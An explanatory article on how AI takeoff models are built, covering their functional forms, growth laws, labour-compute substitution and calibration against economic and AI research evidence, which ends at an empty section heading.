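# Functional-Form Choice and Parameter Fitting in AI Takeoff Models

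## What a takeoff model contains

An AI takeoff model is a set of equations for forecasting how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research that improves it. Takeoff speed is the time AI takes to go from a stated level of capability, such as automating AI research, to a much higher one. The models share a feedback loop. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it, better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces still better AI systems. The first step is already under way. The paper cites figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showing that AI wrote only a few per cent of the code the company approved in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026.

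The feedback loop can run through software, hardware or both. A developer can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, but new chips and data centres take years to build. The simplest models therefore hold hardware fixed and include only software progress.

### A minimal model in three equations

Research effort, R, is the combined input to research. It comes from research labour, L, and experimental compute, E, the computing power on which researchers run their experiments:

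R = L^α E^(1−α)

The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to labour. Raising both inputs by 10% raises R by 10%.

Research effort then improves algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, so that when A doubles, half the compute will do:

change in A per year = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ (delta) only sets the scale. λ (lambda) is the percentage rise in the rate of discovery from 1% more research effort, and it falls below 1 when people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. β (beta) determines how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is above 0, the same effort yields a smaller proportional gain in A as A rises.

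The last equation closes the loop by turning better algorithms into more researchers:

L = H + c A K

H is the number of human researchers, and K is inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models. The constant c converts the product of A and K into an equivalent number of human researchers. AI labour therefore grows with A even if K stays fixed.

Economists measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the others stay fixed. If α is 0.6, then 1% more labour gives 0.6% more research effort. When an input is raised to a power, as it is here, the elasticity equals the exponent and is the same at every level of the input. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so if λ is 0.5, the same 1% of extra labour speeds up discovery by 0.3%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this property in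 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to measure the strength of a whole feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities around it.

Even this small model contains strong assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues also combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single R, which they note assumes that every input acts on the existing stock of algorithms in the same way. This assumption lets a modeller apply the history of human research to future AI research. The labour equation is cruder still, because an algorithm that reduces the compute needed for training need not reduce the compute needed to run the trained model. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use separate equations for training and inference efficiency.

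The three equations leave out some obstacles. Chan and colleagues point out that a training run can take three months or more, and that human-made training data may run short. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) presents a far larger model, but lists data and the delay between developing and deploying AI among the things the model leaves out.

### Form and parameters

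An equation's functional form is the set of variables it contains and the way they combine. The equation for A raises research effort and existing efficiency each to a constant power and multiplies the results. The parameters δ, λ and β are numbers that a modeller estimates or sets by judgement. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where visitors can enter their own parameter values for Davidson's model and see how the forecast changes, while the equations stay fixed.

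The same choice can be part of the form in one model and a parameter in another, however. Suppose three modellers hold research effort constant, start A at 1, and adjust δ so that A doubles in the first year, but use different values of β. After ten years, A has reached 1,024 with β = 0, about 26 with β = 0.5, and 11 with β = 1. The modeller who used β = 0 may never have thought of β as a number to estimate, because an equation in which the change in A is proportional to A has no visible β.

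In the growth model that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990, a constant number of researchers produces a constant rate of growth. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, generalized that model by letting the exponent on existing knowledge vary. He called the exponent φ (so φ = 1 − β) and observed that Romer's equation imposes φ = 1. He added a second parameter for how quickly the number of product lines rises with population. On a chart of the two parameters, one school of growth theory corresponds to a single point and Romer's school to a line. At all other points, growth either explodes or ends up proportional to population growth. Jones concluded that without empirical estimates nobody could say which school described the world best.

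The equation for research effort contains a choice of the same kind. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour can replace compute. A Cobb-Douglas function, which is a product of powers such as L^α E^(1−α), sets σ to 1. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, present it as one case of the CES family, in which each function has a constant σ. The value of σ matters most when one input far outgrows the other. With σ = 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but with σ below 1, the scarce input caps research effort. A modeller who uses Cobb-Douglas therefore assumes σ = 1, even if σ doesn't appear in the model.

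The larger families also rest on assumptions. Trammell and Korinek remark that in practice the substitutability of labour and capital may vary with their relative abundance and over time. Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a doubtful functional form for discovery by leaving the function unspecified and working only with its elasticities at a given moment. Elasticities measured today can support a claim about whether progress is accelerating today, but forecasting when AI will reach some distant level requires their values at every level in between, which a functional form supplies.

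### Calibration and output

Modellers calibrate a takeoff model by choosing parameter values that make it reproduce measured quantities, using judgement where measurements are lacking. They then use the model to predict whether progress will accelerate without further growth in human labour or compute, how fast takeoff will be, or when it will happen.

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate a yes-or-no condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is met when three quantities multiply to more than 1.

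- The returns to research, r, equal λ/β in the minimal model. When growth is steady, r also equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Taking both to triple each year gives r = 1.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency comes to about 6.5. They read it off the historical relation between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks.
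- For the response of research effort to capability they found almost no evidence, so they solved for the value that would tip the balance. It is 1/6.5, or roughly 15% more research effort for each extra point on the index.

They then compared that threshold with a reported productivity gain. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic engineers in a 2026 survey reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

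The answer is no, but only for the period they averaged over. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens the result. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average. Their figure for the growth of research effort is partly a guess, because AI companies do not publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI workers. If effort has grown faster than threefold a year for the same progress, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

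Chan and colleagues get a more dramatic result for a different case, in which AI has taken over all of AI research. Progress then accelerates if r exceeds 1, and they cite central estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. This result does not contradict the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which concerns AI as developers use it now.

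In the simplest model, the time a takeoff lasts is a distance divided by a rate. In an example from Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report*, training some weaker AI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^30 computing operations, and training an AI able to do virtually all cognitive tasks would take 10^36, a million times as many. If spending on training grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and computing power per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at 40%, the rates add up to 110% and crossing the gap takes about 13 years.

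That sum does not allow for AI speeding up its own development. Davidson's main estimates show how much such additions can change the result. His best guess is a 10,000-fold gap between AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that can perform all of them. He estimates the time to cross this same gap with three different sets of equations. A simple calculation without AI automation gives 8 years. Modelling human investment in more detail, with extra bottlenecks, raises this to about 12, and letting AI automate research and the wider economy lowers it to about 5.

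Davidson also ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which draws many sets of parameter values at random and solves the model for each. Epoch AI, which wrote the code, reports that across 10,000 draws, the median time from AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks to AI that could automate all of them was 2.9 years, with a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. Every draw used the same equations, so the range reflects uncertainty about the parameter values but not about the equations themselves. Davidson then adjusted the range by eye for some of the model's limitations, such as in how it handles sudden jumps in capability and delays in deployment. This widened the range to between 0.3 and 20 years and left the median at about 3.

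To forecast a date as well as a speed, the modeller must also estimate how far today's AI is from the starting level. Davidson's median year for AI that could perform virtually all cognitive tasks was 2043. The model's online documentation, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives 2045 and a slightly slower median takeoff of 3.6 years.

### Where the equations come from

Economists developed most of this mathematics to explain rising living standards. Romer started from the premise that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. His model implied that economic growth should accelerate as the population, and with it the number of researchers, grows. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model. The equation for A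 above, with β greater than 0, is based on Jones's version.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modeled AI by treating research as a collection of tasks that machines gradually take over. When automation proceeds steadily, their model reduces to the 1995 equation, except that effective research effort grows faster than the number of researchers because researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer remaining tasks. Davidson combined this approach with Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecasting method, which estimates the compute needed to train advanced AI partly by analogy with living brains. His model has separate production functions for software research, hardware research, and goods and services.

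AI forecasters had a practical reason to borrow from economics, because they needed a rule connecting research input to progress and economists had spent decades testing one against data. Aghion and colleagues argue that if AI is the latest stage of an automation that began more than 200 years ago, then past experience of growth and automation can constrain a model of it. According to Trammell and Korinek, earlier mathematical models of a technological singularity mostly lacked this link to past experience because their builders did not try to fit AI into standard economic models.

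The equations that takeoff models inherit also have a weakness, because the evidence for them comes from human researchers in economies that grew at a fairly even pace. Trammell and Korinek caution that near-constant growth is specific to particular countries in a particular period and may mislead anyone forecasting beyond it. Takeoff models apply the same equations to conditions where AI does the research and growth may be very uneven.

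The modeller makes decisions in roughly the order of the loop. The first is the exponent on A, which determines whether past discoveries help or hinder later ones. The modeller then chooses how labour and compute combine and how automation changes that combination, followed by the measure of progress, the simulation's time step and any upper limit on A. Once the equations are written, the modeller can check whether the historical record would look different under a rival form, estimate the parameters the data allow, and solve the model again with other functional forms to see how much the forecast changes.

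## Choosing how past discoveries affect later ones

Economists call Romer's law (β = 0) fully endogenous and Jones's law (β > 0) semi-endogenous. Under Jones's law, steady growth requires ever more research effort. The two laws can look similar over a few years of human research, but they give very different forecasts once AI does the research.

### Growth with human researchers

Dividing the equation for A by A gives the proportional growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g:

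g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

With β = 0, the last factor disappears. Constant effort then gives a constant growth rate, and if effort grows at a rate n, g grows at the rate λn. One way to justify β = 0 is to assume that each innovation improves technology by a fixed percentage. A 1% improvement adds more to A when A is large, so a constant number of innovations a year keeps A growing at a constant rate. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, trace this assumption to a 1992 model by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt.

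With β above 0 and constant effort, if A starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate g₀, the solution is

A(t) = (1 + β g₀ t)^(1/β)

A still rises without limit, but its growth rate falls towards zero. If effort grows at a rate n, it pushes g up at the rate λn, while the growth of A pulls g down at the rate βg. The two effects cancel when

g = (λ/β) n = r n

Growth slows when it is above this level and speeds up when it is below it, so the model approaches a balanced growth path on which A grows r times as fast as research effort.

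Suppose λ is 0.5, research effort doubles every year, and A initially grows at a rate of one doubling per year. With β = 0.5, r is 1 and A keeps doubling every year, so it doubles 10 times in ten years. With β = 0, A's growth rate doubles every two years. By the end of the tenth year, A has doubled 89 times and is doubling about every 11 days.

The approach to balanced growth can take decades. Near the balanced growth path, the gap between g and rn shrinks at the rate λn. If research effort grows by 4% a year and λ is 0.5, the gap takes about 35 years to halve. A modeller who estimates r by dividing the growth of A by the growth of effort assumes that this transition is over.

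### Closing the loop with AI labour

In a model of human research, the growth of effort comes from outside the equation, through population or spending. AI labour changes that because it grows with A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the simplest case, in which AI does all the research. Labour equals compute times algorithmic efficiency, L = CA, and research effort consists of labour alone. Substituting CA for R gives

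change in A = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

A higher A now enlarges the AI workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also makes further ideas harder to find, which subtracts β. With compute held fixed, progress accelerates if the exponent is above 1, which requires λ > β, or equivalently r = λ/β > 1. On a balanced growth path, A grows r times as fast as effort. Once effort grows as fast as A, r above 1 means that each increase in effort leads to a larger proportional increase in the next round.

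Readers comparing papers need to check what r means, because Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Ord's r and λ/β both equal 1 at the same boundary, but they generally differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.25.

The equation also implies that each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. When λ is greater than β, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor and add up to a finite total, so A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. The cases below all have λ = 0.5, fixed compute and a first doubling that takes one year.

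| β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | 0.71 | 3.3 years | after 3.4 years |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.84 | 5.2 years | after 6.3 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 years | none |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 75 years | none |

Under Romer's law, the exponent is 1 + λ, which is above 1 for every positive λ, so fitting λ to data can change only the date of the singularity. If λ were 0.1, the singularity would arrive in about 15 years instead of 3.4, and if λ were 0.01, it would arrive in about 145. The exponent also stays above 1 if the model includes experimental compute but holds it fixed, because αλ then replaces λ, where α is the weight of labour in research effort. A modeller who chooses β = 0 therefore assumes, before looking at any data, that AI research will accelerate without limit.

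Under Jones's law, whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio r = λ/β, which has to be measured. The difference λ − β determines how quickly it accelerates. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the singularity comes after 6.3 years. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, r is still 2 but the singularity comes after 29 years. An estimate of r is therefore enough to forecast whether progress will accelerate, but a forecast of takeoff speed also needs a value for λ or β.

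Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects A to become infinite. The model must fail before the date of the singularity, perhaps because A approaches some upper limit. It could still be useful until then, because growth near a singularity is so fast that an equation might describe an increase in A of many orders of magnitude even if it holds for only a few years. Ord also shows that the singularity depends on using a power of A, since some other growth laws are faster than exponential but never reach infinity.

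### Evidence from human research

Romer knew that a larger stock of knowledge might make discovery harder, but wrote in 1990 that recent history gave no evidence of it. Comparing research effort with productivity growth provides evidence against the simplest form of his law. Economists usually measure productivity as total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given combination of labour and capital. Ha and Howitt report Jones's observation that the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) has grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, while TFP growth has not increased. If β were 0 and λ were 1, TFP growth should have risen more than fivefold. Even with λ at 0.5, it should have more than doubled. A value of λ close to 0 would fit the data, but would mean research effort has almost no effect on progress.

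Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for the same pattern within industries, products and firms. They calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate of each measure of progress by the effective number of researchers, which they defined as R&D spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. They found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's business school, research effort rose almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans and between six- and tenfold for cotton and wheat.

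The calculation sets λ to 1, so β is the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1% rise in A. The figures below come from Bloom and colleagues' *Online Appendix* (2019), which repeats the analysis with a wage that rises 1% a year faster than in the main paper. The last column is 1/β, which equals r when λ is 1. For steady growth, a lower λ would reduce β in the same proportion and leave r unchanged.

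| Measure of progress | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| TFP, semiconductor industry | 1975–2011 | −4.6% | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| TFP, US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Corn yields, first of two measures | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 | 0.2 |
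| Sales of publicly traded firms | three decades | −10.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Research productivity fell in every row, but r is well above 1 for chips and well below 1 for the whole economy. Research productivity fell faster each year for chips than for the whole economy, but r is still higher for chips because A, which in their case is chip density, grew much faster. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore counts against β = 0 but does not show that an AI feedback loop would die out. A model produces a singularity if it assumes that AI research resembles chip research, but not if it assumes that AI research resembles research in the whole economy.

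Cotton is an exception to this pattern on one of its two measures, where research productivity rose by 2.3% a year, which gives a negative β. Bloom and colleagues gave no β for new drugs because they could count only the number approved each year, not a percentage improvement. Between 1970 and 2015, research effort on drugs grew by 6.0% a year while productivity fell by 3.5% a year.

A value of r below 1 also does not rule out acceleration when compute can grow. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take r for the US economy to be about 0.32, based on the main results of Bloom and colleagues. They then consider an economy where capital, including computers, does all the work and people reinvest part of the output in more capital and more research. Growth accelerates in their model if r plus the exponent on capital in production is above 1. With r at 0.32, any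 exponent above 0.68 is enough, and standard arguments put it near 1. The requirement that r exceed 1 applies to software progress on a fixed stock of hardware. (Unlike Jones, Erdil and Besiroglu write φ for β.)

### The challenge from patent data

The inference that β is above 0 assumes that productivity growth measures the growth of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested this assumption by separately examining how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. They matched US patents to census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. In their data, research spending rose threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same divergence that Bloom and colleagues found.

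Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D nevertheless rose. Within firms, a 1% increase in R&D spending was associated with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more by 2016. The link between a firm's patents and its later growth did not weaken either. The part of firms' growth that their own patents do not explain did decline. Fort and colleagues suggest that regulation, market structure or weaker spillovers between firms could account for this decline.

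They also object to how Bloom and colleagues fit the law. Jones's equation has a single constant β, and letting β differ by sector or period makes it possible to match any history exactly. They know of no study that ties slower growth directly to a larger stock of ideas.

The result's implication for β is less clear because it depends on what patents measure. If they measure additions to A, then patents per unit of effort equal δA^(1−β) when λ is 1. This quantity rises with A for any β below 1, so the finding contradicts the values of 2.5 or more for the whole economy but does not distinguish a β of 0 from one of 0.5. If each patent instead raises productivity by a fixed percentage, patents per unit of effort measure research productivity, and a rising ratio would make β negative. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that firms do not patent all of their ideas and that patents vary in quality,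 though they found similar increases when they weighted patents by citations. The firm-level elasticities are also not estimates of λ, which includes duplication between firms.

AI researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so they don't have to infer it from sales or GDP, which also depend on many other things.

### Spreading research over more products

After Romer's simplest law failed, Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and others developed fully endogenous growth models in the late 1990s that keep β at 0 but can accommodate rising research effort. Young proposed that a growing economy develops more kinds of product, which spreads research more thinly. Doubling the number of researchers does not speed up improvement if they have twice as many products to improve.

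Ha and Howitt write a single equation that contains all of these theories. With Q for the number of product lines and N for population, and with κ (kappa) for the exponent that they call β, it is

g = δ (R/Q)^λ A^(−β), where Q is proportional to N^κ

Romer's and Jones's laws both have κ = 0, but β is 0 in Romer's law and above 0 in Jones's. The product-line models have β = 0 and κ = 1, which is the single point on Jones's chart of growth theories. In these models, if a constant share of the population works in research, R and Q grow together, so their ratio and g stay fixed. Steady growth therefore requires a constant share of resources for research, whereas under Jones's law it requires growing research effort.

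Ha and Howitt could test this difference because the growth rate of the R&D workforce in the G5 countries had fallen more than threefold since 1953. Jones's law implies that TFP growth should eventually have fallen too, possibly after first rising. US TFP growth averaged 1.4% a year between 1950 and 2000. It slowed until 1975 and then recovered, with no significant trend over the whole period. R&D spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP in every year from 1957 to 2000, as the product-line models require.

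They followed this comparison with two statistical tests.

- **Cointegration.** Two drifting series are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them does not drift. When TFP growth is stable, Jones's law requires the logarithms of research effort and productivity to be cointegrated. Ha and Howitt could not detect such a relationship with any of three measures of effort. The product-line models require the ratio of effort to product lines not to drift, and the tests supported this for all seven measures of the ratio.
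- **Forecasting.** Ha and Howitt fitted both theories to part of the data and forecast the rest. Jones's law did much worse because it kept predicting a slowdown that had not arrived by 2000. The product-line models did not fit the path of TFP much better within the sample.

The case for the product-line models depends heavily on how one measures research. Five of the seven ratios had statistically significant upward trends. The G5 research workforce relative to US employment rose each year by about 2% of its average value, so it roughly tripled over the half-century. With β = 0 and λ = 1, growth should have tripled as well. The share of GDP spent on R&D showed no significant trend, but a modeller needs a reason to prefer that measure other than its agreement with the theory.

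Ha and Howitt concede that failing to find cointegration does not prove its absence, and that the whole period may have been a transition with long lags. This is plausible because Jones's law converges slowly. With research effort growing at the G5 average of 4.7% a year, the gap between actual and balanced growth takes about 15 years to halve if λ is 1, and about 30 if λ is 0.5. Fifty years of data would cover only two or three half-lives. Ha and Howitt reply that if the lags are that long, nobody can test the theory's long-run predictions with the available data. Tests of drift are also sensitive to the number of lagged terms included, and too few can make a drifting ratio look stable.

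Later work has not settled the dispute. Saunoris (2011), in *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications*, found support for the product-line models in US data from 1960 to 2007. *Accounting for Productivity Growth*, an analysis of South African manufacturing, found evidence for them only in chemicals, machinery and transport equipment, and basic iron and steel. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Kruse-Andersen (2017) and Herzer (2022), in which semi-endogenous growth fits recent data better than its rivals.

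### Whether the product-line argument applies to AI

In the closed loop, the product-line models avoid a singularity only if the number of product lines grows as fast as AI research effort. Suppose Q is proportional to the AI workforce raised to the power κ. With β = 0 and compute fixed, the equation becomes

change in A ∝ A^(1+λ(1−κ))

If κ is exactly 1, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. If κ is anything less than 1, A reaches a singularity. With κ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes one year, the singularity arrives after about 29 years, compared with 3.4 years when κ is 0.

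The economic argument for κ = 1 is hard to apply to AI research. In the original models, the number of product lines grows because a larger population includes more people who can start businesses, or because a larger economy can support more products. AI workers who improve algorithms inside a company are not customers and do not each found a firm. If the number of product lines, Q, grows in proportion to GDP, and AI research effort grows a hundredfold while GDP doubles, effort per product line rises fiftyfold.

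A developer could also put most of its AI workforce on one general-purpose model and use each improvement across many products. Unlike a better corn seed, which doesn't improve cotton yields, a better training method for a language model can benefit coding, translation and research at once.

A weaker version of the argument could still hold. As AI systems spread, developers may need separate research on robotics, biology, small models for phones and different types of chip. That would make κ positive and slow the loop, but it gives no reason for κ to equal 1. A modeller who adopts the product-line law should therefore state what counts as a product line in AI and how the number of product lines responds to research effort. If that number stays fixed, the model reduces to Romer's law and accelerates for any positive λ.

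### Choosing with thin evidence

Neither theory has strong empirical support. Trammell and Korinek call the empirical causes of technological growth highly uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu say that high-quality evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to obtain, though they favour the semi-endogenous theory for three reasons.

- It predicts accelerating growth when technology limits the size of the population, which is consistent with the long-run historical record.
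- It predicts that growth should stop accelerating when population growth slows, as happened in the 20th century.
- It implies that long-run economic growth should be of the same order as population growth, at most about 3% a year.

The list covers one theory's successes and does not assess its rivals on the same points. The historical acceleration is the most relevant of the three to AI because it involved a similar feedback loop, in which better technology supported more people, who then produced more technology. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that growth over the past million years was roughly proportional to population size. But both Romer's and Jones's laws can produce such an acceleration, so the record is stronger evidence for the loop than for either law. Erdil and Besiroglu note disputes over the reliability of the ancient data, and give some weight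 to theories in which institutions matter more than the number of researchers.

A sceptic of both laws could extrapolate past progress instead. This works as long as research effort keeps growing at its past rate, but it gives the same forecast whether the AI workforce doubles or grows a millionfold. A semi-endogenous law fitted to a period of balanced growth matches extrapolation if effort keeps growing at that rate, but its forecast changes if effort grows faster or slower.

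The semi-endogenous law also has the practical advantage of including Romer's law as the case β = 0, so a modeller who is unsure can use a range of β values that starts at 0. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the modeller considers every value of β between 0 and 2 equally likely. The probability that r is above 1 is then 25%, and estimates from AI software can raise or lower it. Romer's law sets that probability at 100% before any estimates are considered.

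## Choosing how research labour and compute combine

In a takeoff on fixed hardware, AI labour multiplies as algorithms improve, while experimental compute stays constant. How much the extra labour adds to research effort depends on the equation that combines the two inputs. Some models leave compute out. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers a scenario in which cognitive labour alone drives progress, but acknowledges that experiments probably also play a big role.

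### Three formulas

The CES function is

R = [α L^ρ + (1−α) E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The exponent ρ (rho) is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, and papers use either. It is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas function of the minimal model, R = L^α E^(1−α). As σ approaches 0, it approaches fixed proportions, where effort equals whichever input is smaller:

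R = min(L, E)

The formulas differ in what they assume happens when compute is scarce. Under fixed proportions, an extra researcher adds nothing if no compute is left for their experiments. With σ between 0 and 1, extra labour helps, but effort cannot exceed E(1−α)^(1/ρ), however large the workforce. Cobb-Douglas has no ceiling, but effort is still zero without any compute. With σ above 1, researchers can make progress without experiments.

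Suppose α is 0.5, L and E both start at 1, and compute stays fixed. Research effort then rises with labour as follows.

| Labour multiplied by | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | σ = 0.5 | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

In the last three columns, the elasticity of effort with respect to labour starts at 0.5. After labour doubles, the three results are still within 10% of each other, but after a thousandfold increase, the largest is 133 times the smallest. The elasticities also diverge as labour grows. After a tenfold increase, the elasticity is 0.09 with σ = 0.5, still 0.5 under Cobb-Douglas, and 0.76 with σ = 2.

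Cunningham and colleagues leave the function unspecified because it depends on how much greater intelligence helps research and on how AI systems differ from people, both of which they consider poorly understood. They warn that if the inputs are strong complements, the elasticity may fall and an acceleration could be temporary.

Economists often choose Cobb-Douglas for convenience. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) list a balanced growth path and a constant share of income for each input among its attractions, and constant elasticities among its restrictive assumptions. They applied the function to five decades of AI research with a weight of 0.20 on compute, inferred from the share of value added that US research organisations spend on pay. It followed the growth of papers and patents reasonably well, though AI benchmark scores rose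 faster. Because they assumed Cobb-Douglas, the fit provides little evidence about σ.

Compute's weight is also uncertain. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts it at about two-thirds, based on a guess at how AI companies split research spending between compute and researchers. That figure concerns the activity that takeoff models describe, whereas the 0.20 comes from research organisations of every kind.

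### The conditions for an explosion

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what each value of σ implies for the feedback loop. In its model, a company has a fixed stock of compute and an AI system that can fully replace its researchers. Labour follows the same equation as in the minimal model, so once A is large, the human part is negligible and L is proportional to A. The feedback loop then depends on how fast R grows with A in the law of discovery, change in A = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

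Progress accelerates without limit if the exponent on A is above 1. If σ is below 1, effort levels off at a ceiling and the exponent is 1−β, which is above 1 only if β is negative. If σ equals 1, effort grows as A^α and the exponent is 1−β+αλ. If σ is above 1, the labour term outgrows the compute term, effort becomes proportional to A, and the exponent is 1−β+λ. Whitfill and Wu write φ for 1−β and γ for the weight on compute, which is 1−α here.

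| σ | Research effort when A is large | Whitfill and Wu's condition | The same condition in terms of β and r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | constant | φ > 1 | β < 0 |
| 1 | proportional to A^α | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | αλ > β, or r > 1/α if β > 0 |
| Above 1 | proportional to A | φ + λ > 1 | λ > β, or r > 1 if β > 0 |

The condition for σ below 1, a negative β, is by far the hardest to meet, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers already produce accelerating progress without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu call this fairly implausible, and most of the evidence Bloom and colleagues gathered in other fields is against it. A modeller who sets σ to 0.5 has therefore nearly ruled out a software-only explosion before estimating r.

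When σ is below 1, even Romer's law gives only steady exponential growth, although it gives a singularity for every positive λ under Cobb-Douglas. In the example with σ = 0.5, effort can at most double. If λ is also 0.5, unlimited AI labour would raise the growth rate of A by 41%.

Under Cobb-Douglas, the threshold that r must exceed for an explosion depends on the weight given to compute. If compute and research labour have equal weights, the threshold is 2. A weight of two-thirds on compute raises it to 3, well above the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Ho and Whitfill point out that this correction puts all their estimates below the threshold. A compute weight of 0.20 lowers the threshold to 1.25, near the bottom of the range of central estimates.

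These conditions describe what happens in the limit, which may be very far away. With equal weights and σ = 0.99, the ceiling on effort is 2^99 (about 6 × 10^29) times its starting level. No forecast would reach it, yet the model counts as one in which an explosion is impossible. How long acceleration lasts is more useful for forecasting.

Progress accelerates as long as r times the elasticity of effort with respect to labour exceeds 1. When σ is below 1, that elasticity falls as labour grows, so any acceleration eventually ends. The table assumes equal weights, fixed compute, research done entirely by AI and a generous r of 4.

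| σ | ρ | Ceiling on research effort, relative to the start | Growth in AI labour before acceleration ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 | 3-fold |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 | 9-fold |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 243-fold |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 102 | about 1,500-fold |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | about 59,000-fold |

If r were 1.9 instead of 4, progress would slow from the start, because 1.9 × 0.5 is less than 1. It would speed up later only if σ were above 1.

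### The argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues for expecting σ below 1. Its authors knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they cited Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. They concluded that a software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

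Davidson responded in a Forethought research note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that he was not sure where the tenfold figure came from. It could come from the elasticity condition. With equal weights and σ = 0.7, acceleration ends before AI labour has grown tenfold for any r below about 3.7.

Epoch AI adds that programmers have automated much of their own work, first with software libraries and then with language models, without an explosion in research progress. It also notes that, among software fields, AI has both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This match suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not show how far extra researchers could substitute for experiments.

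Some of Davidson's objections concern whether a CES function fitted elsewhere can describe an explosion at all, and the others concern whether raw compute is the right input.

### The ceiling and the problem of extrapolation

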